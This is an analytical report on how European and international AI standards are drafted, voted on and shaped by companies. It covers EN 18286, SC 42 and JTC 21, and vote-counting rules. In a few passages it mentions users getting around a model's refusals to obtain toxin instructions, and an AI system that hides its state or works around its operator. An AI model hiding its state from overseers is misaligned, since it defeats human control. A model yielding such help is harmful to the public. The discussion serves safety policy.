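If the final version of EN 18286 follows the draft, providers can't rely on it alone even to meet all of Article 17. That article requires a risk management system, and the draft's table of legal coverage lists this requirement as covered only if the provider's system complies with Article 9. JTC 21 has been writing a separate standard for risk management, prEN 18228, but in October 2026 EN 18286 was the only one the Commission had cited. A provider therefore had to show by other means that its risk management complied with Article 9.

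The draft's scope limits its coverage of severe harm more than its definitions do. Deaths from a biological weapon are plainly harm under the draft, and its definition of a serious incident includes a death and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that applied the text to its most capable model would have to take such events seriously. But the standard is mainly for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it is capable. The draft also sets no limit on a system's capabilities.

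### What the work programmes cover

SC 42's scope is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", which is broad enough to cover any AI safety topic, including loss of control. JTC 21's scope is also broad, but iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* records that its documents should primarily support EU legislation, policies, principles and values. Within these limits, each committee's projects reflect its own choices.

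The table lists the closest work in each programme. The SC 42 entries come mostly from the committee's September 2024 plan, and the JTC 21 entries from its drafts and published scopes of 2025 and 2026.

| Subject | Closest work in SC 42 | Closest work in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Amendments on generative AI; ideas for work on training data for large language models | Evaluation of language processing systems for accuracy |
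| Agents, which plan and take actions themselves | Use cases of people and machines working in teams | No dedicated standard |
| Dangerous capabilities | Testing of AI, including red teaming | No dedicated standard |
| Loss of control | Controllability; human oversight | Human oversight |
| Functional safety | Three-part series, ISO/IEC 22440 | Left mainly to standards for particular products |
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance on it | EN 18286; risk management |

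SC 42 has grown since that plan, and newer projects may have filled some of the gaps. This is most likely for agents, which were only beginning to reach the market in 2024.

SC 42's programme treats general-purpose models mainly as a technology to describe. The committee has amended existing standards to include generative AI, and its data working group has discussed how to build datasets for training large language models. This work may be useful to developers, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

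Red teaming is probably the most promising item on the list for addressing dangerous capabilities. Testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, which can show that a customer service bot is rude or that a model gives useful advice on nerve agents. The standard's scope will largely determine which of these problems a company has to look for. If the standard describes only how to organise the exercise, a company could follow it without testing for weapons advice.

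Article 15 of the Act requires cybersecurity protection against people who attack an AI system or exploit its weaknesses. It does not cover a model that attacks other people's computers. A standard could therefore make a model very hard to steal or corrupt without limiting what its authorised users can do with it, although the theft of a dangerous model would itself be serious.

SC 42's controllability project, which is relevant to loss of control, led to ISO/IEC 8200. The standard covers observing a system's state and transferring control of it, for example to a human operator. Controlling a more capable system would require both, but the standard doesn't address a system that hides its state or works around the operator. A researcher who wanted to cover that case could propose a revision, since the standard already deals with controllability.

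In October 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency in the first part of its trustworthiness standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that by July 2026 the title of that part had become "Logging". The request still requires JTC 21 to cover human oversight, so it will presumably do so in a separate text. Anyone who had joined the drafting of part one to work on oversight would have needed to notice the change and join the work on that text instead.

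Work on functional safety is much more advanced than work on AI safety. In 2024 SC 42 had four projects in its joint group with IEC's functional safety specialists, including all three parts of ISO/IEC 22440. Functional safety work could start with an established profession, familiar methods and companies that already buy such standards. AI safety has researchers and tests, but fewer people whose employers would gain from sending them to a committee.

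The European standardisation requests don't cover general-purpose models. Article 40 of the AI Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires requests to cover developing these models with less energy, but the ten subjects requested in 2025 don't include this. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test its code of practice for these models before it launches technical standards.

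One reason to wait before writing a standard is that a code is easier to revise. If a committee fixed today's capability tests in a European standard, companies might have to pass an outdated test for years. This is a good argument against fixed thresholds, but a weaker one against standards for reporting how a test was done or which capabilities a developer did not test. Those standards could remain useful as the tests changed, and writing them would give experts practice at standards work on the subject.

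## How a text is drafted, negotiated and voted

Once SC 42 has approved a project, a working group writes the text, and national bodies comment on it and vote. Under ISO/IEC's Directives, an international standard normally goes through five stages.

| Stage | Who receives the draft | Time allowed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft | Experts in the working group | Until the group agrees | Anything within the scope |
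| Committee draft | SC 42's P-members and O-members | 8 to 16 weeks for each round | Technical content |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | 12 weeks | Technical content, in answer to comments |
| Final draft | All national bodies | 6 weeks | Obvious editorial errors |
| Publication | The public | 6 weeks to prepare | Errors the secretariat has confirmed |

A project has 36 months to reach the final vote. The head office of ISO or IEC automatically cancels a project that misses this deadline or hasn't reached the enquiry six months before the deadline. The committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. According to ISO's circular on the new rules, this single limit replaces a choice of several development tracks.

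### From working draft to publication

Suppose SC 42 is writing a standard on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the draft requires developers to test the model they intend to release. A research institute thinks this is too weak, because a model that refuses during the test to explain how to make a toxin might still explain it to a user who gets around the refusal. The institute wants developers to also test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

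If the institute has an expert in the working group, she can propose the sentence herself at the working draft stage. National bodies don't vote on the draft then. The project leader normally runs the discussion, which continues until the group reaches consensus, so the expert mainly has to persuade the people who attend. If her change would expand the project's scope, two-thirds of the P-members voting must also approve it.

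SC 42 then circulates a committee draft. An institute with no expert in the group can still get its sentence considered if a mirror committee submits it as a national comment. Within four weeks of the comment deadline, the secretariat compiles the comments and proposes discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revised one, or going on to the enquiry. If it proposes either of the last two and two P-members object, the committee must hold a meeting. The rounds continue until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus.

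The enquiry is the first stage at which every national body votes on the text, including those that don't belong to SC 42. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes, the chair can send the new text to a final vote or hold one more enquiry, lasting eight weeks. A draft that fails can go to another enquiry or back to the committee stage. The committee can also turn it into a Technical Specification, a document with less standing than a full standard, or cancel the project.

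At the final vote, national bodies can only approve the text, reject it or abstain. The committee keeps their comments for the next review. If the institute first hears of the standard at this stage, the sentence it wants added will probably have to wait for the next edition.

### The comment table

National bodies send their comments in a table with one row for each comment. A row identifies the clause, labels the comment as general, technical or editorial, explains the problem and proposes new wording. The last column is for the response. The institute's row might look like this after the working group has discussed it:

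| Clause | Type | Comment | Proposed change | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | Technical | Refusals can hide a capability that users later reach | "The developer shall also test a version that does not refuse" | Accepted with a change: "should" instead of "shall" |

In a standard, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The institute's sentence is in the text, but as a recommendation, so a developer can follow the standard without running the extra test. The group could also have accepted the wording as proposed or refused it with a reason. Committees must respond to every comment but don't have to agree with any. A comment that only describes a problem is easier to refuse than one with usable wording, because somebody in the group would have to write the missing sentence.

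The tables can be very long. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), written for people following JTC 21, reported more than 1,300 comments on the committee draft for risk management and more than 1,100 on the one for quality management. Discussing 1,300 comments for five minutes each would take over 100 hours. A group will probably deal with many of them in batches, and an unusual point can easily be lost if the commenter isn't there to explain it.

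A response to a comment doesn't always settle it. According to ETUC, by December 2025 the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider comments. For its part, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 set up a group in 2022 on how to handle ballot comments and began to carry out its recommendations the following April.

### When an objection counts as sustained opposition

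A draft can move from the committee stage to the enquiry once there is consensus. The definition of consensus requires the absence of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The ISO/IEC Directives treat an objection as sustained opposition only if:

- somebody expresses it at a meeting that keeps minutes;
- an important part of the interests concerned maintains it;
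- it is incompatible with the committee's consensus.

The committee's leaders decide in each case which interests are concerned and whether the objection meets these conditions. If it doesn't, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. They can record the objection and continue if meeting it would undo the agreement on the rest of the document. If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting can be enough to send the draft to the enquiry.

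An expert who objects to the word "should" only by email, or only once, has not met the conditions. She should object at a meeting, check that the minutes record her objection, and object again when the next draft is circulated. She should also look for support, because the leaders could reasonably treat one institute's objection as a single opinion among researchers. That would be harder if three national delegations and a consumer organisation made the same objection. The Directives don't settle whether AI safety is a concerned interest in its own right, so that depends largely on the leaders' judgement.

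### Counting the votes in SC 42

An enquiry draft has to pass two tests, and the same tests apply to the final draft:

1. at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
2. no more than one-quarter of all the votes cast are negative.

Neither test counts abstentions or negative votes without technical comments. Votes from national bodies that aren't P-members count only in the one-quarter test.

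Suppose 21 P-members vote yes, 9 vote no, and nobody else votes. The draft passes the two-thirds test with 70% support but fails the one-quarter test because 30% of the votes are negative. If 8 O-members also vote yes, 9 of the 38 votes are negative, or 23.7%, and the draft passes both tests.

O-members can also block a draft. With 24 P-members in favour and 6 against, a draft passes. If 4 O-members vote no as well, 10 of the 34 votes are negative, or 29.4%, and it fails.

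If all 49 of SC 42's P-members voted yes or no and nobody else voted, 13 negative votes would be enough to block a draft. If all 26 O-members voted in favour, blocking it would take 17 negative votes from P-members. Supporters of a contested text therefore have good reason to contact O-members, which may have no strong view and might not otherwise vote.

Votes are counted differently when SC 42 shares a project with another committee. Under a 2026 ruling by ISO's management board, reported by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), the two-thirds test counts only the lead committee's P-members, while the one-quarter test also counts votes from the partner committee's P-members. So the partner's members can help block a text, but they can't make up for weak support in the lead committee.

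The Directives require less for Technical Specifications, which need only an eight-week ballot and approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting. The draft with 21 votes for and 9 against would therefore pass. ETUC lists SC 42's red teaming document and the three parts of its functional safety series as Technical Specifications, so opponents of a strict red teaming text would need more than a third of the P-members voting to stop it.

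### Weighted voting in CEN and CENELEC

JTC 21's drafts go through similar stages. The public enquiry includes a vote and lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for more time before it starts. The Formal Vote on the final text lasts eight weeks. The main difference is that large countries' votes count for more than small countries' votes under CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations (2026).

A European standard in CEN needs at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Three large countries that together have 36% of that population could therefore block a text that all the others supported. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes, with a fixed weight for each member.

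For standards that answer a request from the Commission, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for only what the regulations call Blue-type members, broadly the national bodies of the EU and the European Economic Area. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains that the rules changed to comply with a 2022 EU regulation. If the Blue-type members approve a text, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If only the Blue-type members reject it, the committee and the technical boards discuss the text. If there is still no consensus, the Blue-type members on the boards decide by weighted vote.

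This limits what a British institute can do about the AI Act's standards through BSI. BSI can send experts to JTC 21, comment and vote, but its vote can't help block a text that the Blue-type members support. The institute might do better to work with colleagues in Germany or France.

Once a European project starts, members may not normally publish a new national standard on its subject. After CEN and CENELEC approve the European text, members bound by the result must publish it unchanged as a national standard, usually within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A member that finds an urgent health or safety problem must propose an amendment to the European text. The restriction applies to individual projects, not whole fields, so a national body can still write a standard on dangerous capabilities if no European project covers them.

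### Adopting international texts in Europe

The Vienna Agreement allows CEN and ISO to develop a text together, and the Frankfurt Agreement is a similar arrangement between CENELEC and IEC. When the international side leads, SC 42 drafts the text and the European members vote on it in parallel. JTC 21 has used this route for standards on logging and on evaluating language processing systems, and has joined the functional safety series.

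A European expert who wants to change one of these texts has to go through SC 42. When the logging draft went to enquiry, ETUC told JTC 21's experts to work with their national bodies on the international ballot. The American and Chinese national bodies also vote in that ballot. Later changes have to go through SC 42 too, because ISO and IEC review the text and the European side doesn't start its own review.

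CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a finished international standard. JTC 21 voted 21 to 0, with 5 abstentions, to accept a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and the enquiry ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Adoption makes it a European standard, which is convenient for companies that already hold the certificate. It doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's rules on quality management, though buyers who see "EN" in front of the number may well assume it does.

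### The October 2025 acceleration package

By autumn 2025 JTC 21's standards were well past their original April deadline. Slides from that September in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) list the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed for consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard as causes of the delay. The committee had already shortened its administrative steps and added staff and other resources. The Commission's emphasis was different, and it attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

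On 30 September, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new JTC 21 projects that weren't directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had gone through enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. The boards accepted that some of the postponed proposals met a market need. A proposal on dangerous capabilities would also have had to wait, since the request didn't cover them.

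Two weeks later the boards adopted the package, which created a small drafting group for six late drafts and let the committee skip the Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said they were meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The ordinary rules let a committee skip the Formal Vote only if the enquiry vote is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. If it accepts one, the members must vote on the new text. Under the package, a positive enquiry vote is enough to skip the Formal Vote, and the committee can leave the comments for the next version. Skipping the Formal Vote removes the members' last chance to reject the text, though they could not have improved it at that stage. The more serious loss is that comments made at the enquiry can no longer improve the first edition if the committee takes the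 shortcut.

At its November plenary in Copenhagen, JTC 21 also presented a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission said it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, while the drafters could still fix problems. ETUC reported that the Commission had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft and found so much to improve that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The drafters knew that the Commission could refuse to cite the finished standard, whereas a consumer group with the same criticisms could not have counted on a rewrite.

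Some experts in JTC 21's working groups objected to the boards' decisions, but ETUC's newsletter mentions their concerns without giving names or arguments. According to the newsletter, JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan that he had prepared with the convenors and project leaders and that took the concerns into account. Even before the package, a complainant to the European Ombudsman had argued that the Commission had not made sure the process was inclusive, transparent and accountable. In January 2026, in slides for a meeting of committee officers hosted by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC described its right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth" and said it could not find 34 experts to influence the vote of every national member.

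The argument for the package was that late standards also do harm, because companies and authorities need to know what the law requires. That is a fair reason for time limits and for the Commission's early assessment, but a weaker one for postponing comments that the committee agrees with.

The package did not bring the drafts back on schedule. In December 2025 JTC 21 expected the enquiry on the first part of its trustworthiness standard to open on 23 January, but the enquiry draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is dated May 2026. The risk management group had hoped to finish its draft by mid-December, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went to enquiry with a May date. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed both as under development after two other JTC 21 standards had come out in 2026. One of these, on the skills of professional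 AI ethicists, was not part of the Commission's request.

The other was EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It went through a Formal Vote, so it didn't use the main shortcut. Its working group had unanimously agreed on the enquiry text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting at which they adopted the package. So the small drafting group had little to do with the first standard to be finished. How JTC 21 handles the enquiry comments on risk management will be the harder test of the package.

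### Where a minority can change a text

A single expert has the best chance of changing a text while it is a working draft, because she doesn't need a national vote and colleagues with no strong view may accept a sensible sentence. At the committee stage, she needs at least one national body to take up her point. Two P-members can force a meeting at that stage, and again after the enquiry if they disagree with the chair's decision on what to do next, but the other members can still refuse the change.

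The enquiry can give a few national bodies bargaining power. In the example with 21 votes for and 9 against, the draft fails. If two of the nine opponents abstained in a new ballot, 7 of the 28 votes would be negative, which is exactly one-quarter, and the draft would pass. So the project leader has a strong reason to offer those two countries a change they care about. A national body that wants "shall" instead of "should" can use this leverage, but it has to vote no and give technical reasons. It can't vote yes on the condition that the wording changes. If it votes yes and adds a comment, the project leader has less reason to make the change because the vote is already secured.

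A large enough minority can still block the text at the final vote and send it back to the committee. A smaller minority can do little more than record its objections for the next review.

Delay helps some minorities more than others. If a project runs past its time limit and ISO cancels it, a company that wanted no standard gets its way, while an AI safety institute that was holding out for a better text would lose the whole standard. If time is running out, the institute could suggest publishing the draft as a Technical Specification. The Directives allow competing specifications on the same subject, so a committee that can't agree on one way of testing for dangerous capabilities could publish two and let developers try both.

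## Who takes part and what company influence has changed

A national body can object to a draft or bargain over it only if its experts notice a problem, so it matters who those experts are and who pays them. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, but two organisations have described the committee's make-up, and they disagree about whether companies are in the majority.

### Two counts of JTC 21

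In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias baked in*, which identified 143 people who took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The report doesn't explain who the other 29 were.

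They found most of the names by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. They added people whom colleagues had described as members, and a few more from conference profiles. They couldn't confirm every membership, although several of their sources thought the list looked accurate.

The European Commission gave a different picture in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025, it said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It gave no percentages and didn't say how many people had answered. The results are on the committee's online platform, which outsiders can't access.

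Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission both had a stake in the answer. Corporate Europe Observatory had made the complaint the Commission was replying to, and the Commission was defending a process it had started and had paid to make more inclusive.

For her doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Mélanie Gornet (2025) studied the membership of working group 4, which drafts JTC 21's trustworthiness standard. She had joined the group through the French national body, AFNOR. Using the group's registration list, she looked up the employer of each of its 218 members and found that about three in four worked for private organisations, a broad category that includes consumer associations and standards bodies. Multinational companies employed almost a third of the members.

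| | LinkedIn search | Committee questionnaire | Working group list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2025 | Cited in February 2026 | May 2025 |
| People counted | 143 | Not published | 218 |
| Source of each person's affiliation | Online profiles | The expert's own answer | Online search by the researcher |
| Main result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia and "independents" | About 75% private, including associations and standards bodies |
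| Who is missing | Members who don't mention JTC 21 online | Experts who didn't answer | Members of the other four working groups |

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from how consultants are classified. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, companies make up 38% of the people identified, and there is a corporate majority only if consultancies are included. The Commission's summary has a category of "independents", which it doesn't define. A self-employed consultant could reasonably choose that label on a questionnaire, even if most of her income came from one technology company. If seven of the 24 consultants had counted as independents, and none of the 29 unexplained people worked for a company, companies and consultancies together would have been a minority in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures.

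Nobody can classify all 24 consultants correctly without knowing who pays each one. There are good reasons to count them with companies. Corporate Europe Observatory found several people from Deloitte and from Ernst & Young, whose clients on AI standards are unknown. Some of its sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. But other consultants advise small firms or public authorities, and some may want to learn the standards early so they can sell advice on them.

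It is also unclear how well each count represents the committee. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports that JTC 21 had more than 300 experts by early 2025, so the LinkedIn search found fewer than half of them. The search probably overrepresented consultants, who can use their committee membership to advertise their services, and it may have missed employees whose companies prefer them not to discuss the work. The questionnaire came from a task group on inclusiveness, so it may have overrepresented people who cared about that subject and had more reason to answer.

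The Commission's position had also changed. In its written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of technical standards. The task group sent out its questionnaire about two months later. Some people will have joined or left in between, but the different way of counting probably explains more of the change.

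None of the counts measures how much work people do. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work in practice and at most five wrote the standards. If all five worked for companies, it would matter little that academics and civil society made up half the list. The counts also don't identify AI safety specialists. A researcher on weapons misuse would be counted under academia or civil society, along with people who work on consumer contracts or discrimination.

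Corporate Europe Observatory found that over half of the company representatives in JTC 21 were from European companies and just under a quarter were from American ones. The Americans' share came to about 13 people, or 9% of everyone identified, which weakens the common claim that American technology companies dominate JTC 21 by numbers. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, and Amazon had two. If these companies have unusual influence, it must come from how they use their places.

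### Companies in the national committees and SC 42

Company employees may have more influence in the mirror committees, because these decide how each country votes. Three national bodies disclosed enough for Corporate Europe Observatory to count their members. Its *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that 56% of members represented corporate interests in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

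A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. A large American company can therefore argue for the same wording in Berlin, Paris and Dublin before JTC 21 discusses it, while a small German company can normally influence only the German position. When that discussion starts, several countries may already support the wording, and their delegates may not know that it came from one company.

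Microsoft employees also regularly headed the delegations of Germany, the United Kingdom and Ireland to JTC 21. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee, so Microsoft didn't control these votes. But positions rarely cover everything that comes up at a meeting, so the head has to improvise. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

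There are no figures for SC 42 comparable to those for JTC 21. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find for ISO came from a 2004 study, long before SC 42 existed. Industry and consultants made up half of the participants in that study, researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. People who had worked in both AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was much less diverse than JTC 21 and consisted almost entirely of large technology companies, though this is their impression rather than a count.

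SC 42's business plan doesn't list its officers' employers, but some are known. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the committee's chair was a vice president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm, and the convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. ANSI, the American national body, had nominated the chair, who worked for part of a Chinese company. A table of officers by country can therefore be quite misleading about whose interests they might share.

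### How numbers become influence

Gornet, working with Hélène Herman, interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. The experts included academics, consumer representatives, public officials, small-firm owners and employees of the largest technology companies. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported wide agreement among them that the system was hard to understand and short of experts.

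Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. JTC 21 has five working groups, with several drafts under discussion at once. A company with four experts can send someone to most of the important meetings, and the four can keep each other informed. A lecturer who does this work between classes has to choose one or two drafts and may learn about a change in another too late to argue.

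A team can also make support for a proposal look broader than it is. One experienced expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points and later turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. A chair judging whether there is consensus may reasonably give weight to agreement among seven countries, but would probably give it less weight after learning that the experts all worked for the same company.

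Gornet's interviewees talked openly about recruiting allies. One had brought about fifteen people into CEN and CENELEC, and another said that recruits with similar views gave their side more weight in negotiations. The second expert also said that delegates settled everything at the coffee break and only confirmed it in the plenary. Civil society experts did the same things on a smaller scale, sharing strategy with each other and sometimes joining forces with academics and small companies.

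Small companies can gain influence if they start early. The head of one small firm told Gornet that drafting the standard had changed the balance of power with much larger companies, and that the firm now offered to help them comply. They also hoped that countries would adopt definitions matching the firm's product, and called this "self-serving". People seldom admit to such motives unless they have them, so the remark is good evidence that companies try to fit standards to their products, though sixteen interviews are too few to show how often they succeed.

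Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that build AI applications, including the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. They reported that participation and influence in the committees were uneven, which they attributed mainly to the staff and money the work requires. They also wrote that American technology and consulting companies were often the majority of participants, but they gave no count. Corporate Europe Observatory's much smaller figure for American companies makes this claim doubtful, at least for JTC 21 as a whole.

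Robert Kilian, Dominik Ebel and Linda Jäck have interests of their own. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI association. Ebel works at CertifAI too, and Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, an investment firm. They would be expected to speak up for smaller European companies. Their study is still useful because it describes a conflict between companies, which people tend to overlook when they argue about industry and civil society. A large company that takes part learns months in advance what a standard will require and meets the people who will interpret it. Even if it never changes a word of the standard, it can prepare while its smaller competitors wait for the published text.

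### What companies have changed in AI standards

The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission rejected as a way to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard. Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that a Microsoft employee had edited it in SC 42 and was the editor of the corresponding item in JTC 21. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

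The companies lost in that JTC 21 wrote its own standard with the AI Act's definition of risk. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, because large companies preferred to keep the work at the international level. There is no direct evidence of this. A company that already had an ISO/IEC 42001 system would have wanted Europe to accept it, and would have argued for that even if it did not want a delay.

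The same expert also blamed company lobbying for the small number of requirements in SC 42's standards, many of which contain only recommendations. "Requirements cost industry a lot of money," the expert said. This is plausible, but it is harder to establish why a standard uses "should" (a recommendation) instead of "shall" (a requirement) than to check that it does. Recommendations are also easier for countries to accept when their own laws differ from the standard.

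Inexperience with the technology also produces weak standards. Several of Gornet's interviewees thought AI was changing too fast for precise requirements, and JTC 21's experts had agreed to keep the requirements in the trustworthiness standard fairly general. Gornet concluded that standards bodies were being cautious to avoid hard choices about values. A committee with no company employees might have written similarly general requirements.

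Company influence is easier to see in the choice of starting text. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on AI risk can submit it, and the other experts then discuss changes to that policy. The company has less to change if the finished text stays close to what it submitted.

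Companies' advantage in SC 42 can carry over to JTC 21. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 had under development closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory identified an editor for seven of those texts, and six of the editors represented companies. The SC 42 and JTC 21 expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition of risk until JTC 21 had to compare it with the AI Act. The definition came from ISO's general template, so companies didn't need to argue for it.

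This kind of influence is probably the most important for AI safety. A standard on testing for dangerous capabilities would very likely start from what the leading developers already do, since few other organisations have long experience of such testing. Their procedures might be good, but the first draft could leave out a test that none of them ran. Someone else would then have to notice the gap, propose the test and defend it, and might be the only participant whose employer had nothing to lose from adding it.

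### Office Open XML and the cigarette test

Two older cases are better documented than any in AI. They involve very different products but show how a company can win a vote and how an industry can shape a test that later becomes part of the law.

Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, competed with the Open Document Format, which IBM supported and ISO and IEC had adopted in 2006. Ecma, an industry standards body, had already made Microsoft's format a standard, so the format could go through a fast-track process in which JTC 1's members voted on a finished text instead of drafting one.

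In September 2007, by ISO's figures, 53% of the votes from JTC 1's participating members were in favour and 26% of all votes were against, so the draft failed both the two-thirds and one-quarter tests. Members could change their votes after a meeting to resolve comments. By the end of March 2008, the draft had 75% of the participating members' votes, with 14% of all votes against, and it passed.

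Gornet describes accusations of vote buying, committee stuffing and government intervention. The list of irregularities she cites comes from an association that campaigned against the format, so it isn't neutral. But the national votes were open to this kind of pressure. In Sweden, about twenty companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted in 2007. The committee supported the format, but the Swedish national body annulled the result because one member had voted twice.

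A company can influence an ISO ballot without having a vote if enough friendly organisations join enough mirror committees to get the national bodies to vote its way. Some countries may have changed their minds in 2008 for good reasons, since the meeting had also changed the text, and IBM was lobbying for the other side. The case is strong evidence that companies can contest an ISO ballot country by country, but weaker evidence that one company can do so without an equally determined opponent noticing.

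ISO has a committee for tobacco, and one of its standards specifies how a machine should smoke a cigarette so that a laboratory can measure the tar and nicotine. The machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters of many "light" cigarettes, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left these holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers and took larger or more frequent puffs, so they could inhale far more tar and nicotine than the machine measured.

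In a 2001 article in the journal *Tobacco Control*, Stella Bialous and Derek Yach used tobacco companies' internal documents to describe the industry's role in this work. Much of the research behind the committee's standards came through CORESTA, a tobacco science association in which the companies played the leading role. The companies had the laboratories and the data, and health researchers were mostly absent. The EU later set legal limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and required laboratories to measure them with ISO methods.

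This method gave consistent results but didn't measure what smokers inhaled. A standard that let developers test only a model that refuses dangerous requests could go wrong in the same way, with every laboratory getting the same reassuring result. The comparison has limits, because AI companies have published a good deal about how users defeat their safeguards, and independent researchers can test many models themselves. But those researchers, or someone who reads their work, still need to be on the committee when it chooses the test conditions.

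### The case for industry's leading role

Industry's best argument for its role in writing standards is that it knows how the technology works. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people and industry expertise. Kilian and colleagues, who criticise the power of large companies, also want more technical experts to draft the standards. They prefer standards that set a measurable result and let companies choose how to reach it, and say these take deep expertise to write. Much of that expertise on the most capable models is inside a few companies. An outsider may propose a test that sounds sensible but takes months to run, or that a model could pass by chance.

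Companies are also the main users of harmonised standards, and they need to know what an authority will accept. Kilian and colleagues estimated that companies needed at least 12 months to implement the AI Act's standards, but the timetable then in force left them about half that. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the study, puts the time for a single standard at 6 to 12 months, and JTC 21 was planning about 35 standards. People who have never implemented a standard can easily overlook how long this takes. If a standard is impractical, companies may ignore it and show compliance in some other way.

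Basing standards on existing industry practice has advantages too. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, asks for standards to use industry practices wherever possible to avoid inconsistencies. A bank that operates in thirty countries would have good reason to prefer one way of testing its software to several slightly different ones. Reusing a method that works also saves time, which JTC 21 has badly needed.

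The system depends on companies for its experts. The complainant had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI providers and deprive JTC 21 of much-needed knowledge. Without company experts, many drafts would stop unless somebody else paid for replacements. Companies also disagree with one another, as Microsoft and IBM did, and a company that sells safety testing may want stricter standards than one that has to buy it.

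Most of this is convincing as a reason for companies to take part, but less so as a reason for them to lead. An engineer can explain how long a test takes and what it might miss without editing the standard or heading a national delegation. Knowing what a requirement would cost is useful to the committee, but a company can also use that knowledge to decide which requirements to resist.

The argument about applying the standard leaves out the people it is meant to protect. A hospital patient or someone living near a chemical plant doesn't have to implement anything, but may suffer if the standard is weak. In severe accidents, the company that cut corners might bear only a small part of the loss. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) raises the same problem at the level of the law, warning that heavy reliance on harmonised standards could move regulatory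 power to private actors.

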